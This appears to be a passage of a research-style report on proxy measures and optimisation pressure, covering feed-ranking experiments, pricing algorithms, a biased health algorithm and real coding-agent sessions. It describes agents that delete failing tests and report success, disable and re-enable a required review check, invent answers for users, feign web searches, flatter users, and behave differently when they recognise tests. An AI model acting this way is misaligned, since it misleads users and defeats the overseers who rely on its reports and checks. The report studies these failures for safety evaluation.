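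Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently in tests by running the same task with and without signs that it is a test. The simplest way is to tell the model whether the situation is a test or real, but the results are hard to interpret. The statement also gives the model information about who might get hurt, and the model may still respond as if it were in a test when told the situation is real. Removing the artificial details takes longer but is more convincing, and it makes the test more like real work. Records of actual sessions offer a separate check.

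OpenAI, whose models lead Gray Swan's table, is cautious about its own results. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it amended the card to identify which alignment tests it had built after training, which helps readers judge whether the model could have practised on similar tasks. OpenAI also warned in the amendment that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to weigh that absence against the remaining failures, the evidence of test awareness and the limits of monitoring.

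Even if the score reflects sincere good conduct, the broadband company needs to adjust it for how often its own chats contain a temptation to break the rules. All of Gray Swan's scenarios contain one, but most support chats do not. A rate of 0.8 per cent across a million chats a year would mean 8,000 hacks, but if only one chat in 100 contained a temptation, there would be 80. The test doesn't measure that share, but the company can estimate it from its own records.

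## Field studies of recommendation, pricing and health algorithms

Companies were applying optimisation pressure to millions of people long before they deployed language-model agents. Social media feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, pricing software searches for profitable prices, and hospitals use risk scores to choose patients for extra care. Researchers have studied these systems' effects on people for years, sometimes with randomised experiments. However, many well-known claims about the systems rest only on correlation, and the experiments support some of those claims much better than others.

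### How a feed ranks posts

A social media platform has far more posts available than any user will read. Its software predicts what the user would do with each post and sorts the posts by a weighted sum such as

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share).

Each P is the predicted probability that the user takes a given action, and each w is a weight the company chooses. Twitter's formula of April 2023 combined predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

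The weights a feed gives to different reactions can change which of two posts ranks higher. *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes figures from The Wall Street Journal (2021) for Facebook's 2018 formula: a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a "significant" comment 30. A comment earned the same points whether it thanked the author or insulted them. Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a friend's baby photo, a 2 per cent chance of adding an emoji and a 0.5 per cent chance of writing a long comment. The photo scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.15, or 0.45. For a post about gun law, the chances are 5, 4 and 3 per cent, so it scores 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.9, or 1.15, and ranks above the photo even though the user is less likely to like it.

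### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

When Facebook announced the new ranking in January 2018, Mosseri (2018) wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that it would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". According to internal documents described by CNN's Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook also had a commercial reason. People were liking, commenting and resharing less in late 2017, and the company devised the new measure that December in response. The points were therefore a proxy for two objectives, closer relationships and a busier site, and they track the second much more directly.

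Publishers soon noticed the effects of the change. The Wall Street Journal quotes a complaint from BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti about a post listing things white people are supposedly guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled. A 2019 report summarised by Nieman Lab (2021) found that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages.

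The documents also show that Facebook was slow to correct its weights. From 2017 an emoji reaction, including the angry face, counted as five likes, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. Staff proposed a lower weight in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment and did not cut the weight to 1.5 likes until 2020, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* reports that the company later set the weight of the angry reaction to zero and engagement did not change. If that is right, Facebook had rewarded anger for years without increasing engagement, its own measure of success.

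The average post scored a few hundred points, but some scored a billion or more, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. These figures do not show whether the extreme scores were mostly errors, as they were for the heavy-tailed rating predictor.

All this is good evidence of what staff and publishers believed and of how the formula could reward quarrels, but weaker evidence of how much effect the formula had. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic and had an interest in blaming the algorithm, and a comparison of 2019 with 2017 also includes the effects of everything else that happened in American politics between those years.

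### What Twitter's ranking selected

Earlier studies found that emotional posts get more engagement, but this does not show that the ranking promotes emotion, since people may simply follow emotional accounts. Similarly, later studies found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and outside links, so viewing these channels is not in itself evidence that YouTube's recommendations led people to them.

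Milli and colleagues compared two feeds for the same person. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each user, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely ratings normally vary), and among political tweets the difference was 0.75 SD. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD each. Readers felt angrier after reading them, by 0.27 SD, and thought worse of their political opponents. They also felt sadder, more anxious and a little happier. The researchers had expected ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring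 users back.

Users in the study also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall they rated the ranked tweets slightly higher, by 0.06 SD, but they rated the ranked political tweets lower, by 0.18 SD. In Twitter's own A/B tests, the ranking had made people spend more time on the site. Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable proxy for what users want from most tweets but a poor one for political tweets.

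When the researchers instead ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by what the user said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Users' stated preferences are therefore also a proxy if the aim is a less hostile public. The test was limited because there were only about 20 tweets per user to choose from.

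The audit shows which tweets the ranking selected and how people said each one made them feel. Finding out whether weeks of such tweets change anyone's politics would take a separate experiment that changes people's feeds and measures their political views weeks later.

### The 2020 election experiments

Academics working with Meta ran several field experiments around the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one in which some Facebook and Instagram users got a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Over three months, their political attitudes and knowledge did not change significantly.

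*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 23,377 Facebook users. In the treated group, the researchers cut the share of posts from friends, pages and groups with the user's own political leaning to 36.2 per cent, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. This had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party relative to one's own.

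These results are far better evidence about attitudes than leaked documents are, but "no detectable effect" does not rule out a small one. A blog post by tecunningham (2023) estimates that these two experiments, and a third that removed reshared posts, could detect effects on affective polarisation down to about 0.03 SD, measured after an average of six weeks. American affective polarisation grew by about 1.1 SD over 40 years. Even if social media had caused all of that growth at a steady pace, six weeks' worth would be about 0.003 SD, a tenth of the smallest effect the experiments could detect.

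The post nevertheless argues that social media is probably not the main cause of polarisation. Polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, it grew fastest between 1996 and 2012 among the groups least likely to be online, and other countries show no consistent rise. The experiments provide little evidence for or against this argument.

Another problem was that Meta's 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election also altered the control group's feed. Some of the changes were meant to reduce the visibility of unreliable news. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic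 feed than in the chronological one.

The two studies measured untrustworthiness differently, so their numbers can be combined only roughly. If the emergency changes caused the entire 24 per cent fall and applied throughout, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown about 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. The criticism therefore weakens the finding on misinformation but does not reverse it. It also does not settle whether Facebook's usual feed is more polarising than the one people saw that autumn. Courthouse News reports that the original authors published a reply.

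Another objection is that Meta-backed research counts whatever the fact-checking system missed as trustworthy, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Unflagged misleading material about COVID vaccines had an estimated 46 times the total impact of the material that fact-checkers caught.

### Changing which posts people see

Newer experiments use browser extensions, which let researchers re-rank a feed without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used this method with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, published in *Science* in 2025. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and marked those that expressed at least four. The extension pushed these posts far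 down the feed for one group and added more of them for another.

After a week, people who saw fewer hostile political posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than their control group. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both confidence intervals come close to zero, but the effects are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. The study found no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares. It also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, so ranking by engagement may spread hostility mainly by favouring political posts in general.

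Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, compared the rankings used by Facebook, Reddit and X with five alternatives. They followed 9,386 users for up to six months around the 2024 election. Across all five alternatives, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, and an index of polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. Two had significant effects on their own. One promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and the other inserted posts from reputable news organisations.

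Users spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. X's own ranking evidently did not maximise the time these users spent there, so a platform does not necessarily lose engagement by changing its feed. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, and seven of the ten main outcomes, including support for partisan violence, did not change significantly.

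In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds X offered in 2023, algorithmic or chronological, for seven weeks. They analysed the 4,965 users who completed the final survey. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed raised their engagement and made their opinions on policy and current events more conservative, by 0.12 SD on a combined index. Switching it off had no measurable effect on people who had already been using it. Affective polarisation did not change in either group.

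The researchers attribute the asymmetry to the accounts users followed. The algorithm showed more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. People new to it began following conservative activists, whose posts would stay in their feeds if they switched back to the chronological feed. Long-standing users already followed the accounts the algorithm had led them to, so turning it off removed less from their feeds. However, the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, and may have differed from the rest in ways the survey did not capture.

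### Why the feed experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the same small effect can appear as "no measurable effect" in one study and "a significant reduction" in a more precise one. Stray and colleagues found a reduction of 0.027 SD, which is about the size of the smallest effect the 2020 experiments could detect.

The interventions also changed very different amounts of political content, so it would be surprising if they had the same effect. In 2020, politics made up about 7 per cent of what the median American Facebook user saw, so most of the like-minded posts that Nyhan and colleagues demoted were not political. Piccardi and colleagues recruited people with a minimum of politics in their feeds, and about a third of the posts these people saw were political. The extension removed 91 per cent of the hostile political posts.

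The result from Gauthier and colleagues suggests another possible reason for the null results at Meta. An experiment that switches an algorithm off measures how quickly its effects fade, and they may fade slowly. Nobody has tested this explanation by switching the algorithm on for new Facebook users. The conservative shift is specific to X in 2023. It may reflect what X's owner wanted from the algorithm, or what engaged its users that summer, so it cannot be attributed to optimising engagement in general.

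None of these experiments changed the feed for everyone. When a single user gets a calmer ranking, publishers still write for the old ranking, and friends still share what the old ranking showed them. BuzzFeed complained about this kind of incentive. In a controlled experiment outside the platforms, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that combining personalisation with a reward for engagement polarises an audience. The effect across a whole platform has only been estimated, and tecunningham, for example, guesses that the total effect is 10 or 20 times what the 2020 experiments would measure.

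The experiments indicate that ranking changes what people see and, in some settings, slightly shifts their feelings or opinions. Engagement ranking may also have polarised whole countries, but the evidence for this is mostly correlational.

### High prices without an agreement

Pricing software differs from a feed in that its results depend on what rival software does. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this in a simulated market where each seller used Q-learning, a simple form of RL. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry for every price it could charge in every situation, such as each combination of last round's prices. An entry estimates the profit from charging that price now, plus the later profit it leads to. After each round, the algorithm updates the entry it used:

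new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the new situation).

Here α sets how fast the algorithm learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The algorithm usually picks the price with the best entry and sometimes tries another at random.

The simulated sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. They kept prices high by punishing price cuts. If one seller cut its price, the others lowered theirs for a limited time, then gradually raised them again. The result held with more sellers, with unequal costs or demand, and with various kinds of uncertainty.

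A small example shows why such punishment works. Suppose two petrol stations can each charge a high or a low price, and one of them earns these daily profits, in hundreds of euros:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| It charges high | 10 | 2 |
| It charges low | 15 | 6 |

The low price earns more that day whatever the rival does, so stations that consider only that day's profit both charge the low price and earn 6. Now let δ be 0.9, and suppose the rival responds to a price cut with two days of low prices. The cut gains 5 today but loses 4 on each of the next two days. Those losses are worth 3.6 + 3.24, or about 6.8, in today's terms, so the cut is now unprofitable. Each algorithm can learn this from its own profits, without any concept of an agreement.

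Learning this way is slow. With 15 possible prices and two sellers, there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. Trying each entry 100 times would take 337,500 rounds, or about 92 years for a station that changes its price ten times a day. Real software could use a faster method or learn in a simulation first, though with a simulation its behaviour would depend on how well the simulated rivals resembled the real ones. The experiment shows that independent algorithms can arrive at high prices, but not whether commercial software does.

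### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Because they had no list of the stations that bought it, they searched each station's price history for abrupt shifts typical of such software, for example in how often prices changed. Most of these shifts occurred around the time the software became widely available.

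A second difficulty was that a station might buy the software because its market was already changing, and its margins might then have risen without the software. The researchers therefore used adoption by the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. The method works if a headquarters' decision affects a station's margins only through the software.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues reported that margins rose after stations adopted pricing algorithms, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. For a station earning 8 cents a litre, that would add about 2 cents to the price.

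The difference between markets is the most persuasive part of the study. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations with no rivals nearby. The difference also weakens the objection that a headquarters may adopt a tougher pricing policy when it buys new software, because such a policy should have raised margins at those stations too.

The study cannot identify what the software was doing, because its data cover prices, not the programs that set them. A fixed rule that matches every price cut within minutes would also make price cuts pointless, without any learning. Inferring adoption from prices will also have misclassified some stations. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov, write only that adoption "may have softened competition", which seems about right.

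Pricing also fits the idea of reward hacking less neatly than recommendation feeds do. Profit is close to what a fuel station's owner wants, and the software raised it. The software fails the owner's true objective only if the owner also wanted to compete fairly or avoid breaching competition law. The profit measure does not include the added cost to drivers.

### When cost stands in for need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, which was a flawed measure of need from the start. Sick people usually cost more, but Black patients had less access to care, and health systems spent less on them than on White patients with the same needs.

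*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Comparing scores with signs of illness directly tests whether the score ranked people by need, so the study did not need a randomised experiment.

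Suppose that one group of patients receives 30 per cent less spending than another at every level of illness, and that a hospital offers help to anyone with a predicted cost above £10,000. A patient in the first group would then get help only when as ill as a patient in the second group who costs about £14,300. Predicting cost perfectly would not remove this difference. Nor would lowering the threshold to £5,000, since patients in the first group would still need to be 43 per cent sicker to qualify, measured by what their illness would cost in the second group.

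A different target, such as a direct measure of illness, would remove the difference. Selecting less strictly does not fix a badly chosen proxy, but it does help when the proxy is fair and the pressure on it is too strong. The broadband company could reduce such pressure by choosing among fewer versions of its agent. If it instead ranks complaints by how much compensation similar customers have demanded, people who seldom complain will wait longest however gently it applies the ranking. The company can find this fault before deployment by comparing the proxy with a direct measure of need in a sample of ordinary cases. Errors that occur only under strong selection may not appear in such a sample.

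Facebook's ranking suffered from both a poor proxy and optimisation pressure. Counting an angry face as five likes was a poor proxy from the start, but changing the weight could correct it. Publishers also responded to pressure by learning to write for the formula, and changing the weights gives them a new formula to write for.

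## Records of real work by coding agents

Coding agents leave fuller records than recommendation feeds, whose click records seldom show how the system got the clicks. A session log contains the programmer's requests, the commands the agent ran, their results and the agent's report on its work, so a reader can check the report against what happened. Some logs also include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before or while it acts.

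*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from more than 700 public software projects whose developers had installed a logging tool and agreed to share the results. The programmers objected to the agent's work after about 46 per cent of prompts. Claude Code, the Anthropic agent that produced most of the data, asked a clarifying question in only about 3 per cent of turns.

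### Judging 8,600 sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and colleagues at the research institute Transluce examined 8,600 sessions to find out how often agents create a false appearance of success. Nearly 5,000 sessions came from SWE-chat and the rest from the institute's own use of coding agents. The team measured two behaviours. Overselling means telling the user that the work is more complete, or better checked, than the agent's evidence supports. Monitor evasion means weakening any check on the agent's own work, such as a test suite or a required review, without the user's permission.

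In one case of overselling, an agent had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It could not get one test to work, so it deleted that test and noted the deletion in its reasoning. It then told the user, with a green tick, that the tests had been converted.

Claude Fable drafted a rubric for each behaviour from a short description and some annotated sessions, and the researchers rewrote it by hand. They tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases judged severe and compared the verdicts with a small set they had labelled themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol then made the best case against each severe verdict and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again before Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions.

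*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to undo or unreviewed code going live. Flagrant meant blatant and persistent, or showing signs of bad intent. In one severe case, a project required a reviewer's approval before new code could join the main version. The agent switched the requirement off, added its own code and switched the requirement back on. In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it could not see the page, but the user could check the link at a glance.

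The judge had to label a case not severe unless the log contained proof that it was severe, which pushes the rates down. A false claim counted even if the agent corrected it three messages later, which pushes them up. The checks concentrated on false alarms among severe cases, so they reveal less about what the judge missed. Transluce found lies of omission especially hard to spot, because the judge has to check the whole session to confirm that something was left out.

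| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The public figure of 1.9 per cent for severe evasion implies about 95 cases, 41 of which came from one user's sessions. Without those 41, the rate would be closer to 1.1 per cent. That user's instructions included detailed review rules, which gave the agents more rules to break.

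### Why the two sources differ

The gap is too large to be chance. In the institute's own sessions, the 0.1 per cent figure for severe overselling represents two to five cases, and the 0.0 per cent figure for severe evasion represents at most one. Mild cases are also much rarer there, so the gap can't be explained only by the institute's code seldom going live.

Part of the gap in evasion may come from the kind of project. Transluce points out that a session with no required check cannot contain evasion. But an agent can oversell any piece of work. Differences in the work itself may matter more. The two categories grew out of Ryan Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). Greenblatt often gives agents long, difficult jobs whose results are hard to check, and expects this to make such behaviour more common and more visible.

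Differences in session length could also produce a gap of this size. SWE-chat sessions average about 13 prompts. As an illustration, if an agent oversells in 3.3 per cent of its replies, about 35 per cent of 13-prompt sessions will contain at least one case, compared with 6.5 per cent of two-prompt sessions. These figures are close to the ones in the table, even though the agent behaves the same way in both. Rates per session are therefore hard to compare when sessions differ in length.

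In-house figures can be even lower under a different definition. IT Brief Australia reported in 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate alerts over tens of millions of sessions, or at most one alert per 10,000 sessions.

Transluce publishes a rate for each model but rejects comparisons between them because of the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 oversold in 17.4 per cent of its SWE-chat sessions and Claude Opus 4.6 in 34.5 per cent. This doesn't establish that the newer model is better, because its figure comes from 46 sessions and different people used the two models for different work. If the user with the strict review rules had preferred one model, that model would look far worse on evasion. A fair comparison would give each model the same tasks.

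### From sessions to harm

If the broadband company's programmers run 10,000 agent sessions a month, a 2 per cent rate of severe overselling would mean 200 such sessions. At the 0.1 per cent rate in Transluce's own sessions, there would be ten. The company can find out which rate is closer to its own by checking a random sample of its logs. In a sample of 500 sessions, it should expect about ten severe cases if the rate is 2 per cent and probably none if it is 0.1 per cent.

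Even an accurate count of these sessions would not measure harm. In one severe case, an agent used a tool to ask the user questions and got back sixteen empty answers. It invented a decision for each and saved them as the user's own. The user noticed, and the only damage was a document that had to be withdrawn. An agent that wipes a database by mistake and admits it, on the other hand, does great harm without overselling anything.

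In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring harm. They searched 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat, for episodes in which a programmer visibly objected to what the agent had done. They found 16,118, and the agent had misreported its own work in 22.6 per cent of them. About 90 per cent of the episodes led only to lost effort or trust, and another 8 per cent did damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven did damage that was hard to reverse, or about one per 1,900 sessions. At that rate, the broadband company would have five a month.

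The true number could be higher, because Tang and colleagues counted only what programmers complained about in the chat and would have missed false reports that nobody noticed. Their figures also come from sessions in which somebody was watching. Among problems whose ending was logged, 91 per cent ended only after the programmer pushed back. If the broadband company let its agents work overnight and stopped reading their reports closely, the agents would probably do more damage in the same 200 sessions.

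### What users report

Public complaints provide many more examples of problems, but don't show how often they occur. Reward Hacking in the Wild, a project that collects posts about misbehaving agents, had published 3,607 reports by mid-2026. They come from GitHub bug reports and the forums Hacker News and LessWrong. A language model sorts them by type and severity.

| Severity | Reports | Share |
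|---|---|---|
| Negligible: no real damage | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor: recoverable loss | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant: real cost to recover | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe: irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |
| Unrated | 27 | 0.7% |

The 3.4 per cent is a share of complaints, so it cannot be compared with Transluce's 1.8 per cent, which is a share of sessions. People mostly post when something has gone badly or absurdly wrong. A user who never discovers a false report has nothing to post, and a company that loses data may prefer to keep quiet. The severe share could therefore be too high or too low. The project describes the entries as "reports, not verified events".

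Expert selection has biases of its own. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a list kept by METR, has 44 entries, 24 of them from public documents. Anthropic's documents account for 21 of those and OpenAI's for the other three. This split probably has more to do with how much each company discloses than with how its agents behave. METR adds that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

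The project's essay, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* (2026), presents all the complaints as examples of reward hacking, but the project's own classifier gave that label to only 217 of them, or 6 per cent. It labelled 43 per cent as overeagerness, meaning that the agent did more than the user wanted. The essay argues that overeagerness has the same origin, because training rewarded agents more for finishing the task than for respecting limits, and so they learned to override the limits. That is plausible, but the complaints are not evidence of how the agents were trained.

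### When the prompt is the proxy

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes "reward hacking in userspace", a version of reward hacking that needs no numerical score. A user writes a prompt that captures only part of their intention, leaving out what they took for granted and the options they had already rejected. The agent satisfies the prompt as written but defeats the intention. In the paper's terms, the prompt is the proxy and the intention is the true objective.

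One example is an instruction to maximise test coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. An agent can reach full coverage by writing tests that run every line but never check the results, so they miss any bug that doesn't cause an error.

Belenky and colleagues call this failure structurally identical to reward hacking in training. The outcomes look alike, but the causes may differ. A prompt alone does not give the agent a score to raise, so any optimisation pressure must be left over from training or arise during the session, as when the agent keeps trying until the tests pass. If neither source of pressure is present, an agent that misses the user's intention has made an ordinary mistake.

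### Optimisation or plain error

Some cases are easy to classify. Tang and colleagues describe a programmer who asked for numbered pages and got a page that scrolled forever. Nothing in their account gives the agent a reason to prefer scrolling, so this looks like a simple misreading of what the programmer wanted. They trace 44 per cent of such misreadings to gaps in the instructions. Deleting a failing test is different, because it gets the agent past a check with less work than fixing the code.

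False reports are harder to classify. The chain of thought sometimes rules out a misunderstanding. In one session from Transluce's study, the agent acknowledged that the user had explicitly asked for a full review process, decided that the fix was too small to need one, and skipped it. But its reasoning doesn't show whether training had led it to value finishing over following rules.

The sixteen invented answers are even harder to interpret. Transluce's rubric classes them as fabrication because an empty reply gives no basis for an honest mistake. But language models also produce plausible text when information is missing, and can do so even when there is no score to gain. An answer classed as fabrication is therefore not necessarily a result of optimisation. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about 48 per cent of the false reports they found.

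Comparing how often agents overstate and understate their success might give better evidence. An agent that is merely careless should sometimes report a failure when it has succeeded. Transluce counted only overstatements, so its figures don't allow this comparison. If overstatements were much more common, that would point towards pressure from a score, although agents could also have learned optimistic reporting from human writing. The most direct test would be to repeat a session with the check removed and see whether the agent still deletes the failing test.

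### Tests built from real conversations

Developers can already rerun real conversations with a different model, though not yet with a different check. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a past ChatGPT conversation, removes identifying details and cuts it off after a randomly chosen user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each is used to forecast its rate after release. Once the model is released, the same grader runs on real traffic to test the forecast.

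The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84 per cent of the time. It did less well for behaviours whose rates hardly changed. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that no rate would change.

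GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found in retrospect that their method would have revealed this "calculator hacking" before release. But they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between the test set-up and the live system.

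The main advantage of these simulated conversations is that they look like real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real traffic, it identified at least 98.9 per cent of runs from conventional tests. It also mistook 5.4 per cent of genuine conversations for tests, and the rate at which it labelled simulated conversations as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of that. A model that behaves well in a simulated conversation is therefore less likely to be doing so because it recognises a test.

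Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks, and an unreleased model run on live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. Researchers worked with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model could consult a copy of the code from the time of the session and records of earlier tool responses, among other aids, a judge did no better than chance at picking out the real session.

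Like smaller tests, the method can miss rare failures. Old conversations also cannot contain requests that users will make only once a model has new abilities. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues recommend other kinds of test for those risks.

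## Three incidents in which a score drove unintended behaviour

Some failures pass every check and become known only when they affect people outside the company. The developer can then investigate with evidence outsiders lack, including training data, reward signals and complete logs. OpenAI has published investigations of three such incidents, in which ChatGPT flattered its users, several models kept mentioning goblins, and agents in a security test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI connected each behaviour to something it had rewarded.

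### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT with RL on a weighted mix of reward signals that score replies on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. In an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them.

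OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published later the same week, gives a more specific explanation. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

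An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose flattery lowers a reply's score on the primary signal by 1 point and raises its score on user approval by 2 points. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total score by 0.4. If the weights shift to 0.7 and 0.3, flattery still lowers the total by 0.1. After a second shift of the same size, flattery raises the total by 0.2, and RL starts to favour it.

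The choice of which version to release added pressure in the same direction. OpenAI A/B tested the updated model on a small number of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well in a test that counts them, so the good result was weak evidence of quality. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that a version known internally as HH won the A/B tests because users returned to it more often.

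Besides praising users excessively, the updated model endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

Before the launch, the only warning came from people who had talked to the model at length. OpenAI says some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag flattery. According to The Decoder, the warning was clearer, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too flattering and advised against releasing it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those in the launch process measured flattery. OpenAI gave these favourable results more weight than its testers' judgement and launched the model. The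 rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B tests look good. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but the value of this depends on how it measures satisfaction, because a measure based on return visits would have favoured HH.

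It is not known how much of the flattery came from the new signal. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and did not report training the same model again without the thumbs data. The explanation is plausible, because Williams, Carroll and colleagues found in experiments with simulated users that training on approval taught models to encourage harmful choices. But the update cannot have been the only cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder, the version that OpenAI restored also had problems with flattery.

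### Goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor with a passion for science. During training, OpenAI scored replies written under this prompt with a reward meant to encourage the style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward also unintentionally favoured replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI examined, it tended to score them above other replies to the same problem.

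The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI also reused some of its models' replies as examples for later training, so a habit favoured in one round could enter the next round's examples. Over repeated rounds, even a weak preference can have a large effect. If the broadband company's monthly retraining multiplied the odds of some phrase by 1.5 each time, a phrase found in 1 reply in 1,000 would be in about 1 in 18 after ten months.

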